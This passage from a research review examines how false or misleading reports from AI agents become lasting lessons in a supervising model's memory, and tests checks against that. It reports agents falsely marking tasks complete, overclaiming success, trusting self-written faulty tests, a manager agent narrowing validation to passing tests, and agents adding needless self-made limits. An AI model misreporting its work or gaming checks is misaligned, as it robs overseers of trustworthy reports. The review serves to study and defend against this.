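| Advertising | about $1,700 | about $50 |
| Revenue | about $31,000 | under $200 |
| Gross profit after advertising | $1,913 | −$7 |

The profit figures leave out refunds, written-off stock and overheads, and there was only one run of each kind, but the difference is very large. The unguided firm saw accurate results but stopped advertising when the early returns were poor, so it never collected the later results that might have changed its decision. A strategic model that gives up on split assignment after a few early failures would miss later results in the same way, even if every report it received were true.

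The researchers supplied the better policy, so the firm did not discover it for itself. The clearest case of learning from results came from a lower-level agent. In week 11 of the guided run, the listings agent noticed which search phrases led to the most purchases and rewrote a charger's title to include them. Weekly sales rose from 91 to 189 with no change in price. Because the simulator can save and restart the market at any point, the researchers could replay the same week with the old title to measure how much the new one contributed.

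Zeng and colleagues also gave the firm ten problems, such as advertising that continued after a product had sold out, and ran each one twice. The firm proposed the right action and the chief executive accepted it in 11 of the 20 runs. In another four, the firm did part of what was needed.

The chief executive could see the same business data as all the other agents, so a lack of access to the data did not cause these failures. Reports still helped by directing attention to the relevant data. In one run, customers could not buy six products that were in stock. The head of supply noticed in the first week but had no authority to put them back on sale. The head of demand had that authority and the same data but was planning other work, and acted only after the head of supply sent a message.

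Shared data did not prevent false reports either. On another occasion, the head of supply found 19 products still on sale with no stock and asked the head of demand to pause them. The head of demand sent detailed replies full of figures, but paused none of the products and marked the task complete. Any agent in the firm could have caught this by looking up the 19 products, but agents have little reason to check a task that is marked complete.

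## Experiments on how errors in reports become lasting lessons

In the MiniCorp simulation, the agent's false claim that it had finished its task affected only the 19 sold-out products. If the chief executive had reflected on that claim and stored the lesson that this agent handles stock problems reliably, it would probably have given the agent more of the same work and checked it less.

An error becomes lasting in three steps. A false or misleading result produces a wrong lesson, the lesson changes a later decision, and that decision produces new results that may seem to support the lesson. Most experiments cover only one or two of these steps, usually with a single agent that reads its own lessons.

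### The missing experiment

A direct test would give some strategic models accurate reports from their tactical agents and others reports that include false claims of success, then compare how the two groups assign later tasks. A limited search found no such study, although one may exist.

A few benchmarks come close to testing parts of the process by which errors in reports become lasting lessons. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studies systems in which an orchestrator sends search requests to an executor. In one example, the executor guesses "1913" and the orchestrator adopts the guess as its final answer. The orchestrator can also introduce errors. When GPT-5 delegated questions about books published after its training data ended, it often added the type of publication to the request, and only 4% to 6% of these additions were correct. A strategic model that later reflected on the failed search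 might attribute the failure to the agent instead of its own instructions.

In *ClawArena-Team* (2026), manager models trusted a plausible but wrong transcript when they could have sent the original recording or image to a specialist agent. They also kept outdated beliefs after new information arrived, and these beliefs affected later rounds. This is the closest of the three to a lasting error, but the wrong information did not come from a subordinate's report.

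*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests how agents respond to false claims that correct work has failed. In one task, an agent has already switched a company's logs from a closed server cluster to the only one that still accepts them. A notice then reports that the new cluster is losing some data, which makes the switch look like a mistake, and the agent has to fix the data loss through a subagent. MiniMax-M3 read the records, saw that the old cluster was closed and told its subagent to keep the new one. MiniMax-M2.7 read less and declared that the old cluster "must still be accepting writes".

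None of these examples shows a strategic model storing a lesson and using it on a later task.

### Lessons written after bad luck

Even a true report can produce a wrong lesson, because a good decision sometimes fails by chance. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how often a lesson written after such a failure changes the next decision.

The study used 256 invented worlds. Each has a recurring task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that can do it. A log of 180 to 365 runs of each tool shows that one succeeds 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. The main experiment had three steps:

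1. A scripted agent used the better tool, and the study assigned the run either a success or a temporary failure, such as a busy server.
2. A language model read the record of that run and wrote a lesson, following the instructions from ReasoningBank, the lesson store that Zhao and colleagues also tested.
3. A new session of the same model read the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note, then chose a tool for the next run.

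The note was either the lesson or something else for comparison. The worlds were built so that one more failure could not make the better tool the worse choice.

After a chance failure, the 11 models in the study chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs when they read a lesson written from that failure, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note. The rate was also 0.4% with a lesson written after a success. Every model had the log and information about the failure, so the failure lesson added no evidence about the tools. The better tools succeeded roughly 25 percentage points more often, so the failure lesson lowered the average chance of success on the next run by about 3 points.

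These models clearly responded to the content of their lessons, whereas many agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiments did about as well when their lessons were replaced with nonsense. The difference may be because these models' lessons bore directly on a simple choice between two tools. Nakayashiki also cites *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which found that agents follow retrieved experiences closely, so errors in memory spread. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents rely heavily on traces of past runs.

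In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The lesson's effect was 4.2 points in these worlds and 18.1 points in the others. Without the statement, it was reasonable to suspect that the tool was still broken, so switching was not always a clear mistake. But models with an irrelevant note almost never switched, which suggests that this suspicion was seldom enough to make them switch without the lesson.

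### How a sensible lesson misleads

One of Qwen 3.8 Max's lessons shows how the error can happen. The better backup tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs and the other in 196, and according to the log, failures were independent. After a chance failure, the model wrote that an agent should try the other tool if the first one fails during a run. This is good advice, since a second attempt might still save the backup. But after reading the lesson, the new session started the next run with the worse tool.

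The writer could have prevented this by stating that the advice applied only within the same run, or the reader could have prevented it by noticing that a new run had begun. In another world, Claude Opus 5.5 avoided the problem by writing that one failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advising agents to keep the better tool.

The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the main comparison. The study could rule out an effect of 10 points or more for these three models and for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. After reading the failure lesson, however, Haiku still chose the worse tool 13 times out of 256, and Luna 8 times out of 256. The effect was larger for the other six models.

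Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added a note to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second used the same instructions after successes and failures, and told the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

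| Model | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, with note on judging decisions | Lesson, same instructions for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
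| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

Neither change worked for every model. Mistral Large 4 did slightly worse with the first and slightly better with the second, and both differences were small enough to be chance. The second change probably helped most models because ReasoningBank's instructions for failed runs ask the writer to explain what went wrong and how to prevent it, which assumes that the agent did something wrong. *Phantom Guardrails* (Su Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in models that rewrite harnesses. According to Nakayashiki's summary, these models added protections against nonexistent failures when, among other conditions, their instructions assumed that there had been failures.

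Both changes might also stop a model from learning when a failure reflects a real problem. In these worlds, no tool broke permanently or became less reliable. If a new version of the software company's coding agent really were worse, a strategic model that dismissed the agent's first few failures as bad luck would adapt too slowly.

A model that ignores bad commands can still be misled by its own lessons. In another comparison, some models read a note ordering them to use the worse tool on every run. Kimi K3 ignored the note in all 1,024 cases, but its own failure lessons still led it to the worse tool 12.5% of the time. A company that tested its strategic model only with planted commands would miss this weakness.

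### From bad luck to false reports

A false report of failure would give the lesson writer about the same information as a chance failure, so it could plausibly lead to the same wrong lesson. A false success is more like another of Nakayashiki's tests, in which the worse tool succeeded by luck. The lesson made almost no difference in that test, where models chose the worse tool in 0.4% of next runs with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note.

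This should not reassure the company much, because the models could weigh one lucky success against an accurate log of hundreds of runs. A strategic model may have only a log of what its agents reported. In the earlier bug example, that log would make split assignment look better and so support the wrong lesson.

The study also doesn't show how long the damage lasts, since each model read one lesson once. When the better tool had succeeded on the previous run, models that read the failure lesson chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. A single success might therefore make the lesson harmless, but the better tool can't succeed if the model has already switched to the worse one.

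Nakayashiki fixed the protocol before the main run, which makes it less likely that the result comes from picking favourable measures. However, language models did most of the work on the study, and no outside human has reviewed it.

### When an agent learns from its own answers

A lesson can last much longer if it helps to produce more lessons like it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied this with an agent that keeps adding its own answers to a store. (A different Chen led the VIGIL study of household tasks.)

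The agent answers the same question, such as one about the finances of an invented company, 150 times. Each time, it retrieves eight records at random from the store, answers the question and adds its answer as a new record. The store starts with ten records. In the main experiment, nine of them give a figure with one wrong digit and one gives the correct figure. The prompt does not warn the agent that records may be wrong.

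The store is append-only, which means that the agent can add records but never remove them. The false share *f* is the number of false records divided by the total number of records *n*. If the next answer is false with probability *g*, adding it changes *f* by an average of

(*g* − *f*) / (*n* + 1)

The share of false records therefore tends to rise when the agent's answers are false more often than the records already in the store. Each answer also changes that share less as the store grows.

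The value of *g* depends on the copy probability, the chance that the agent gives a false answer given the share of its retrieved records that are false. Suppose that false records are rare and the agent makes no errors of its own. If it retrieves *k* records, it will find a false one about *kf* of the time. If it copies that record with probability *c*, then *g* is about *kfc*, which is greater than *f* when *c* is greater than 1/*k*. For example, an agent that retrieves eight records will gradually fill its store with false answers if it copies a single false record over seven true ones more than one time in eight.

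In runs based on real facts, this threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 cases. It does not predict which runs will end with mostly false records. When nine of every ten records in the store were false at the start, the false share drifted down on average for four of the five models, but most of those models' runs still ended with a false majority.

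### Mostly true or almost wholly false

Of 220 runs that started with nine false records, 173 ended with more than 51% of their records false, and 39 ended with 31% or less. Only eight ended in between, compared with about 45 if the results had been evenly spread. With Gemma 3 27B, 28 of 44 runs ended with 159 false records out of 160, the maximum possible because one true record could never be removed.

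Two of Gemma's runs diverged from the first answer. In both, seven of the first eight records it retrieved were false, yet it gave the correct answer in one run and the false answer in the other. The first run went on to produce 148 true answers out of 150, while the second produced no true answers. The runs used different invented facts, so the difference in first answers may not have been due only to chance, but each answer then made similar ones more likely.

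This feedback pushes runs to the extremes. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a rule that gave a false answer 30% of the time regardless of what was in the store, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle. Similarly, if three in ten claimed fixes are false and the strategic model stores them all, about 30% of its examples will be false. The share can grow well beyond that only if the stored examples influence what the model or its agents write next. For instance, the strategic model might read an ambiguous new report as another success because the method is already stored as a success.

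Even when only one record in ten was false at the start, half of the runs with one model ended with mostly false records. The figure was 70% for runs that started with three false records in ten and 75% for those that started with five, although each figure is based on only 20 runs. The problem persisted with a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose store ended mostly false in all 20 runs.

Averaging across stores would hide this pattern. If one strategic model's store is almost entirely true and another's is almost entirely false, the average false share is about 50%, which describes neither store. A company that runs several strategic models should therefore inspect each store separately.

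### How much this applies to real lessons

Experiments with invented facts overstate the problem for facts the model already knows. When every record the agent retrieved was false, it always copied the falsehood if the facts were invented. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 real places and their capitals, and the agent copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts the models knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best.

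A strategic model's lessons about its own agents are closer to the invented facts, because it cannot have learned from its training whether the company's coding agents handle split assignments well. But a strategic model keeps receiving new reports, whereas the agent in this experiment saw only what it had written. That agent never attempted a task or discovered that an answer had failed.

Many lesson stores, including ExpeL's, also allow deletion, which can remove false lessons as well as true ones that the model wrongly votes down. The limit of 159 false records out of 160 would not hold for such a store.

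How an agent retrieves records also affects whether errors last. Chen and colleagues' agent normally drew records at random, while systems such as H²R retrieve the most similar entries. In a small test, the researchers replaced random draws with a search for similar text. The share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% when one in ten starting records was false, but rose from 93% to 100% when nine in ten were. The search kept returning the same eight records, so it tended to preserve whatever the store contained at the start. A strategic model that retrieves by similarity could therefore be well protected from errors if its first lessons are right, but have trouble correcting them if they are wrong.

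A contaminated store may still contain the truth. In another test with stores that were 90% false, four models answered correctly 13% to 23% of the time after a single retrieval. With eight separate retrievals, at least one answer was correct for 63% to 75% of the questions. Before an important decision, a strategic model could retrieve lessons several times and check whether they disagree. Disagreement would give it a reason to test the conflicting lessons, though it would not show which one was true.

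### Why early corrections help more

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when some of the 150 new records are guaranteed to be true. They kept the number of guaranteed records fixed and varied only the point at which the agent added them. Without guaranteed records, 47% of runs ended mostly false. The table shows the percentage for each timing.

| Guaranteed true records | Added first | Spread evenly | Added last |
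|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Adding 45 true records at the end did no better than adding none. Part of the reason is that true records lower the false share less when the store is already large. Adding 15 true records to a store of ten, nine of them false, reduces the false share from 90% to 36%. Adding 15 to a store of 145 that is also 90% false reduces it only to 82%. Early corrections also change what the agent retrieves, which makes its later answers more accurate.

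Each percentage in the table comes from only 15 runs, so the exact values are unreliable. Without guaranteed records, 47% of the runs in the table ended mostly false, compared with 79% in a larger set of 220 runs. The ranking of the schedules is more reliable, because early records still did best and late ones worst when the researchers repeated the comparison with 220 runs per schedule.

If the software company can run the official tests on only some of its agents' reports, this result is a reason to check the first reports on a new way of assigning work. Otherwise, the strategic model may have built many lessons on a false success before the company checks it. The company still has to check some later reports, since the false-success rate can change.

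### When agreement protects the error

Chen and colleagues tested a consistency gate, which accepted a new record only if it agreed with most of the records already in the store. The gate helped or did no harm when most of the starting records were true. When most were false, it rejected corrections, and the stores of all five models ended up about 99% false. Gemma had recovered in all three matching runs without the gate, so the gate removed its ability to correct itself.

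A strategic model could make the same mistake with assignments. If most of its lessons favour split assignment because agents overreported its successes, a correct report that whole-bug assignment works better will look like an outlier. Other reports from the same agents can't independently confirm those lessons, because they may share the same fault.

Labeling records by source did not help much either. The researchers added the labels so that the agent could discount its own earlier answers, but the labels changed the results only when they were related to whether the records were true. Similarly, a label such as "reported by agent 7" would help the strategic model only if the model also knew how often agent 7's reports were right.

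### A robot agent that trusted its own test

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that covers most of the steps from a false success to later failures. In this system, language-model agents write programs to control robots and save useful code and notes in a library for later tasks. In one set of simulated experiments, the agents had to decide for themselves whether an attempt had succeeded.

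In its first session, one agent running on Claude Opus 5 wrote a program to check whether the robot had placed an object correctly. It tuned the program on 16 attempts, three of which had failed. In all three failures, the object had not moved, so the agent had no example of an object that moved but ended up in the wrong place.

The program later marked 699 attempts as successful, but 91% of them had failed. It also controlled when the robot stopped, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent saved the program's verdict in its notes as a fact, and it carried over to every later session. This run succeeded on 4.6% of its final tests, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same set-up but without that program.

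The false verdicts clearly ended many attempts too early, but they may not explain the whole difference in the final scores. This comparison includes only three runs, and Wang and colleagues found that runs with the same set-up often vary widely. The case also involves only one agent, which judged its own work. In a company, a tactical agent could write a faulty test and report that its repair had passed, and the strategic model might treat the result as independent evidence. To prevent this, the company needs to know who wrote the test and whether anyone has tried it on realistic failures.

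Scores that agents give themselves can cause similar trouble, even when no separate program checks their work. Nakayashiki cites *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi and colleagues, 2026), which found that agents gave inflated scores to episodes they had got wrong and then reused those episodes. Nakayashiki also cites *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Qinyuan Ye and colleagues, 2026), which found that an evaluator's mistakes can produce false memories.

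### Rules made after one failure

SEAR's agents also drew overly strict rules from real failures. Wang and colleagues examined 116 failed or only partly successful tests on a physical robot. In 87 of them, the robot stopped because of a limit, rule or motion that the agent itself had chosen, typically after a single incident during practice. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 decided that the robot could reach no further than 0.49 metres with its gripper held vertically. Tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended the robot's reach to 0.56 metres. Two test scenes required a reach beyond the agent's limit, and the robot failed both.

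The agent's observation may have been correct for a vertical gripper, but its rule kept it from finding another way to reach the object. A strategic model could similarly conclude from one failed repair that its agents cannot fix database bugs, and then send all such bugs to people without testing the rule again.

Stored experience usually helped in SEAR, especially for models that already succeeded on some of the tasks, but its quality mattered. On RoboLab, a set of 105 difficult simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% without a library of stored experience, 42.4% with its own library, 55.7% with one written by Kimi K3, and 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's library contained many instructions for locating objects but few checks on whether the robot had grasped them. In the failures the researchers inspected, the model kept adjusting old settings after they had stopped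 working.

This experiment suggests a test the software company could run. If its strategic model does better with another model's lessons, or with none, its own lessons are probably part of the problem. The test would not show which lessons are wrong, because it replaces or removes all of them at once.

### Deleting a false belief

Removing one lesson at a time gives more specific evidence. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left 13 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each with no assigned goal. The agents could explore, move objects and keep notes. Afterwards, the researchers gave them tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower, and edited their notes to see which entries mattered.

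When the researchers removed the notes on a particular technique, the agents did worse on the task that needed it. Removing a false belief that an agent had recorded on the island improved performance, so the agent had been using the belief, and deleting it undid at least some of the harm. This result covers only beliefs stored as text, not lessons that training has built into a model's weights.

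The company could test a suspicious lesson the same way, by giving its strategic model the same bugs with and without the lesson, repeating the runs several times and comparing the official test results. Testing every lesson would be too expensive, so it makes sense to start with those the model uses most often.

Without such tests, false beliefs may remain in the notes for a long time, because Cloos and colleagues found that agents rarely deleted what they had written. One agent had noted as fact that it could not put down a certain rock. Hours later it tried again from a greater height, and the rock stayed in place. The agent then experimented with the rock and discovered that throwing it hard enough produced new building blocks.

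## Tests of checks placed between report and lesson

Deleting a false lesson helps only after the strategic model has acted on it. A check can stop the error earlier, when the tactical agent writes its report, when the strategic model receives it, or just before a lesson enters the store. Researchers have tried checks at all three points, but in separate systems.

### A report form with room for failure

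The check that takes the least work is a better form for the report. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests one such form, called an evidence contract. The agent has to fill in four fields: the status of the task, the evidence for that status, any limitation, and the next action. If the test runner crashes after a coding agent repairs the login page, the agent can still write "tests pass" under status, but it has no test results to put under evidence.

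The researchers wrote 100 tasks in which a tool has just failed. For example, an attachment is missing or a program has crashed. Each model received the user's request and a record of the failure, so the test measured only how it reported a failure it could see. Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people scored the 3,600 replies.

| | Ordinary instructions | Instruction to disclose failures | Evidence contract |
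|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful replies | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The contract reduced false success by 21.9 percentage points (95% interval 16.2 to 28.0). It also worked more evenly across models than the plain instruction to disclose failures, keeping false success at or below 2% for every model. The plain instruction lowered false success from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3.

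Usefulness rose, but an agent that has to name a limitation might also cast doubt on work that succeeded, which would raise the false-failure rate *b*. Zhu and colleagues could not measure this because every task in their test was blocked.

Among the first three models tested, tasks in which the user demanded one of a fixed set of answers were a fifth of the set but produced about 60% of the false successes. Under ordinary instructions, the false-success rate was 85% on these tasks and near zero when the request was neutral or merely urgent. In Guo and colleagues' work on upward deception, agents also reported more failures once the researchers removed a fixed answer format. Much of the contract's benefit may therefore come from giving the agent a way to report failure. The experiment can't confirm this because it changed the wording, rules and layout together. The scorers could also recognise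 the contract from its layout, and the study reports no second scoring to check their judgments.

The contract may be less effective on long tasks, where the agent has to notice the failure itself. OverclaimBench's prompt already includes an instruction to explain how the review was scoped, which is close to a limitation field, but most incomplete reviews were still misleading.

### Rewarding admitted failure

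Training can make agents more likely to admit failure without relying on a form. In 2025, OpenAI responded to its o3 model's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. Any claim of success on such a task is known in advance to be false, so it earns no reward.

Later OpenAI models still overclaim. In OverclaimBench's main experiment, the three GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 205 of 219 incomplete reviews (93.6%), compared with 417 of 555 (75.1%) for the other nine models. Smyth and colleagues add that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work.

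These figures do not show that the training had no effect, which would require comparing the same models with and without it. GPT-5.6's training may also have differed from the earlier fix. The tasks differ too. An agent in OverclaimBench could have finished the review but stopped early, so a habit of admitting that a task is impossible might not apply. Training for that case would need examples of incomplete work on feasible tasks and a reward for disclosing exactly what the trace shows the agent skipped.

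### Comparing a worker's status with its work

If some false reports will get through, the strategic model needs a check that doesn't rely on the agent's honesty. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a system with such a check. Reboot translates programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. A manager agent assigns work to worker agents and reads their reports, and every agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

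After each attempt, the worker reports one of five statuses. Wang and colleagues listed what might really have happened in each case and how the system should respond:

| Reported status | What may be true | Response |
|---|---|---|
| BLOCKED | The worker is stuck, could continue, or keeps repeating itself | Suggest a next step, or ask for help if it is in a loop |
| MORE_WORK | It is making progress, making none, or repeating itself | Continue if there is progress; otherwise suggest a next step or ask for help |
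| DONE | The work is finished, is unfinished, or has already failed the same check | Check the work, then accept it, return it or ask for help |
| INFEASIBLE | The task is impossible, or another method exists | Always ask for help |
| ERROR | The worker crashed, hung or returned unreadable output | Resume, restart or ask for help |

These responses come from a validity check and from the manager's feedback. The validity check evaluates the code regardless of what the worker claimed. A validator agent runs the tests and looks for cheating, such as skipped tests or hard-coded answers, and a second agent reviews the code and double-checks the validator's results. The manager compares each report with earlier ones to tell progress from repetition, and gives the worker hints.

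One stage added text-pattern matching to a JavaScript interpreter. The worker first reported MORE_WORK with 122 of 168 tests passing. Over the next attempts the count rose to 129, 143 and 150, so the manager let the worker continue. When the worker reported DONE, all 168 tests passed, but the reviewer found 11 compiler warnings and the manager sent the work back. The system accepted the stage once the warnings were gone.

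Ordinary code enforces the order of these steps. If the manager tries to finish a stage before validation and review, the controller rejects the request. The manager can read the program but not edit it, and the system keeps its logs where the agents cannot change them.

### What the validity check missed

Reboot translated six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines each. Every translation passed all the supplied tests, but pass rates on tests the system had never seen ranged from 62% to 92%, so the final DONE was only partly true of the program.

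This matters when a strategic model compares ways of dividing work. Reboot normally strips a program down to a minimal version, translates that, and restores one or a few features at a time. Wang and colleagues compared this with translating the whole program at once, using the same agents and checks. The table leaves out the largest program, which the system never finished translating all at once.

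| Program | Supplied tests, in stages | Supplied tests, all at once | Unseen tests, in stages | Unseen tests, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 100% | 100% | 91.8% | 85.6% |
| awk | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 71.9% |
| gnu-bc | 100% | 99% | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| mujs | 100% | 100% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| picoc | 100% | 99% | 69.5% | 49.0% |

Staged and all-at-once translation scored almost the same on the supplied tests, so a strategic model that learned from those results would have little evidence for preferring stages. On the unseen tests, the staged method did better for every program. The gap was much larger on a public suite of JavaScript tests, where the staged translation of mujs passed 83.9% of the tests that the original program passes, and the all-at-once translation passed 35.9% after minor repairs to the test set-up. Each figure comes from a single run, but a variant of mujs showed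 a similar gap. The software company could guard against this problem by withholding some official tests from its agents and using only the results of those tests for reflection.

These comparisons measure the benefit of stages. No experiment removed the validity check or the history feedback, so the study does not show how much either contributed.

The largest program, pocketpy, exposed a weakness in the manager. In the first all-at-once attempt, the worker called the original C program instead of translating it. The system caught this, but the manager later judged the task too complex and gave up. Wang and colleagues then removed its option to give up and tried again. This time the manager told the validator and the reviewer to check only the tests that already passed. The controller allowed this because the required steps took place in the required order. A new manager, brought in to repeat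 the whole process as a safeguard, did the same. The result passed 50 of the 83 supplied tests.

A strategic model can therefore corrupt the evidence it learns from. The validity check was independent of the worker but followed the manager's instructions. Code that always runs the full set of tests would fix this particular problem.

The check also required human help. Across the six staged translations, the system made 125 help requests. Another agent resolved 96 of these, and a person answered the other 29, usually in about five minutes. In one case, the person had to correct a validator that had removed 21 tests it was supposed to update. Each translation cost $460 to $1,780 and took 28 to 90 hours, mostly because of the translation work itself.

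Reboot creates a new manager for each stage, so the history of reports guides the current work but doesn't become a lesson for later projects. Reboot shows how to keep many false statuses out of the record a strategic model might learn from.

### Linking claims to evidence

Tests cannot settle some claims in a report, such as that the agent read the whole payment module or that a slow query caused the fault. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that links such claims to the trace. Software first copies the agent's messages, commands and outputs without interpreting them. A model then groups these records into steps and adds labelled links between them, showing, for example, that a command produced a file, that a test checked the file, and that the result supports a claim. A reader can follow the links from a claim back to the original output.

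In one example, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library and reported a single passing test run. The graph showed that the agent first tested the main behaviour, and later discovered how the library treats missing points, fixed its function and tested that case. From the final report alone, a strategic model could learn that the tests passed, but not which behaviour each test covered.

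Kim and colleagues present two worked examples but no controlled test, so it is unknown whether the graph helps anyone find more false claims. The model that draws the links can also get them wrong, so the system keeps the raw records available.

*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) tested a related method on a different kind of claim. An agent compared 2,335 claims from fact-checking collections with the evidence supplied for each. It flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that were unsupported, were contradicted or had mixed evidence, but also 295 of the 900 supported claims. Most claims in that test were faulty. If only one in five were faulty, roughly the share in Yang and colleagues' test of work reports, the same error rates would make about 60% of the alarms false, and a strategic model would spend much of its time rechecking sound claims.

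### Testing a lesson before storing it

Even with accurate reports, the strategic model can draw a bad lesson. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a light check in which the agents that did the work review each proposed lesson against the collected traces, and the system stores the lesson only if they all approve. This can remove lessons the traces plainly do not support, but a convincing false success could mislead every reviewer, because they all read the same evidence and nobody reruns the task.

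Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, tested proposed lessons by trying them out. (A different Tang led the study of coding sessions.) In a preliminary study, they took lessons that an agent had written after finishing a task and measured their effect on four groups of cases. Suppose the software company's strategic model has just learned to give a bug to one agent if it spans several files:

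- Source replay: the original bug and slight variations on it.
- Near transfer: other bugs that really do span several files.
- Boundary contrast: bugs that look similar but call for something else, such as an error message that names several files when only one is faulty.
- Archived success: bugs that the system already handles well.

For each group, the effect of a lesson is the average of

*J*(with the lesson) − *J*(without it)

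where *J* is the score that a test or other outside check gives the result, from 0 to 1.

Improvement on the source episode is a poor test because the model wrote the lesson to fit that episode. The rule "Always use one agent" would fix the original bug as well as the more careful rule would, and only the boundary and archived cases could show the difference. Tang and colleagues found that many lessons helped in near-transfer cases but did harm in boundary cases, and that broad lessons did the most harm. When an agent kept every lesson that improved results on its source episode, errors accumulated as the store grew. Some harmful lessons became useful once the researchers narrowed the conditions for applying them.

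The full method, falsification-gated self-evolution, builds on these results. A model writes each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts: when it applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result, and which outside check can confirm it. The system applies the lesson temporarily and compares results with and without it on 40 cases. The lesson enters the store only if it meets all three conditions:

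- On 8 cases where it should help, the average score rises by at least 0.03.
- On 16 cases chosen to expose a lesson that is too broad, no more than 5% go wrong.
- On 16 cases that the agent already solves, the average loss is no more than 0.01.

If a lesson helps but fails in a recognisable set of cases, the system narrows the lesson's conditions once and tests it again. One lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a user mentioned rescheduling. It raised the score on target cases by 10.4 points but failed 3 of the 16 cases meant to break it, because it also applied when the user wanted a second event or a cancellation. The narrower version, which applied only when exactly one event matched and the user asked to change its time, gained 7.6 points and failed none of the 16. The system rejected outright another lesson, which was to obey urgent instructions in a tool's output.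 That lesson helped on the target cases but failed 5 of the 16 cases meant to break it, some of which contained malicious instructions.

### What the gate gained and cost

With DeepSeek-V3.1, the gated agent completed 78.8% of AppWorld tasks on average. ACE, which keeps revising a written playbook without such a gate, reached 68.2% with the same model. The table shows the results of removing or replacing parts of Tang and colleagues' method. A harmful lesson is one that the system accepted but lowered results on held-out tasks.

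| Version | AppWorld tasks completed | Harmful lessons among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| Without cases meant to break the lesson | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| Without cases already solved | 76.9% | 8.1% |
| Without narrowing | 75.4% | 4.4% |
| A model's judgment instead of outside checks | 74.1% | 9.4% |
| Free-form lessons instead of structured ones | 72.9% | 11.3% |

Structure mattered most, probably because a free-form lesson rarely states when it should not apply. Replacing the outside checks with a model's judgment more than doubled the share of harmful lessons, which fits the poor results of model judges on agents' reports. The gate relies on its outcome signal, so a faulty test like the one in SEAR could make it let bad lessons through and block good ones.

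In one run, the system accepted 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had improved the target cases enough to pass a check based on improvement alone.

Sixteen cases are a small sample, however. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so the 5% limit allows none. A lesson that goes wrong in 10% of such cases would still pass this part of the gate about 19% of the time. The company would need about 59 cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. The accepted lessons in that run had a published average failure rate of 1.28%, but under the default settings it should have been zero. Tang and colleagues may have used different settings.

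The main obstacle for the software company is the amount of work the test requires. Trying 40 cases with and without the lesson could take 80 runs, unless earlier results can replace some of them. That is manageable for a short booking task but burdensome when each run is a software repair. Choosing cases to challenge the particular lesson reduces the work. In Tang and colleagues' tests, about eight such cases exposed roughly twice as many bad lessons as eight random ones. The company could also reserve the full test for lessons that affect many assignments and for the first lessons about a new way of working, since early errors are the hardest to remove.

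A lesson that passes can still go out of date. The system therefore keeps monitoring accepted lessons and stops retrieving those that too often fail to produce the expected result. Without this monitoring, such failures rose from 3.1% to 10.6% of uses. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports that agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 46% of the time after doing an earlier task themselves, but 88% when they instead read a prepared record of that task that ended with a check of the saved result. The agents copied this check, so stored examples that include one may also help an agent notice when the rest of the example no longer holds.

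### Which errors each check catches

An error can enter as a false claim, a wrong explanation of a true result, or a sound lesson that the model applies too broadly. The checks differ in which of these they can detect:

| Check | False claim | Wrong cause | Lesson too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence contract | Yes, if the agent noticed the failure | No | No |
| Training to admit failure | Perhaps, if the task resembles the training | No | No |
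| Validity check | Yes, within what the tests cover | No | No |
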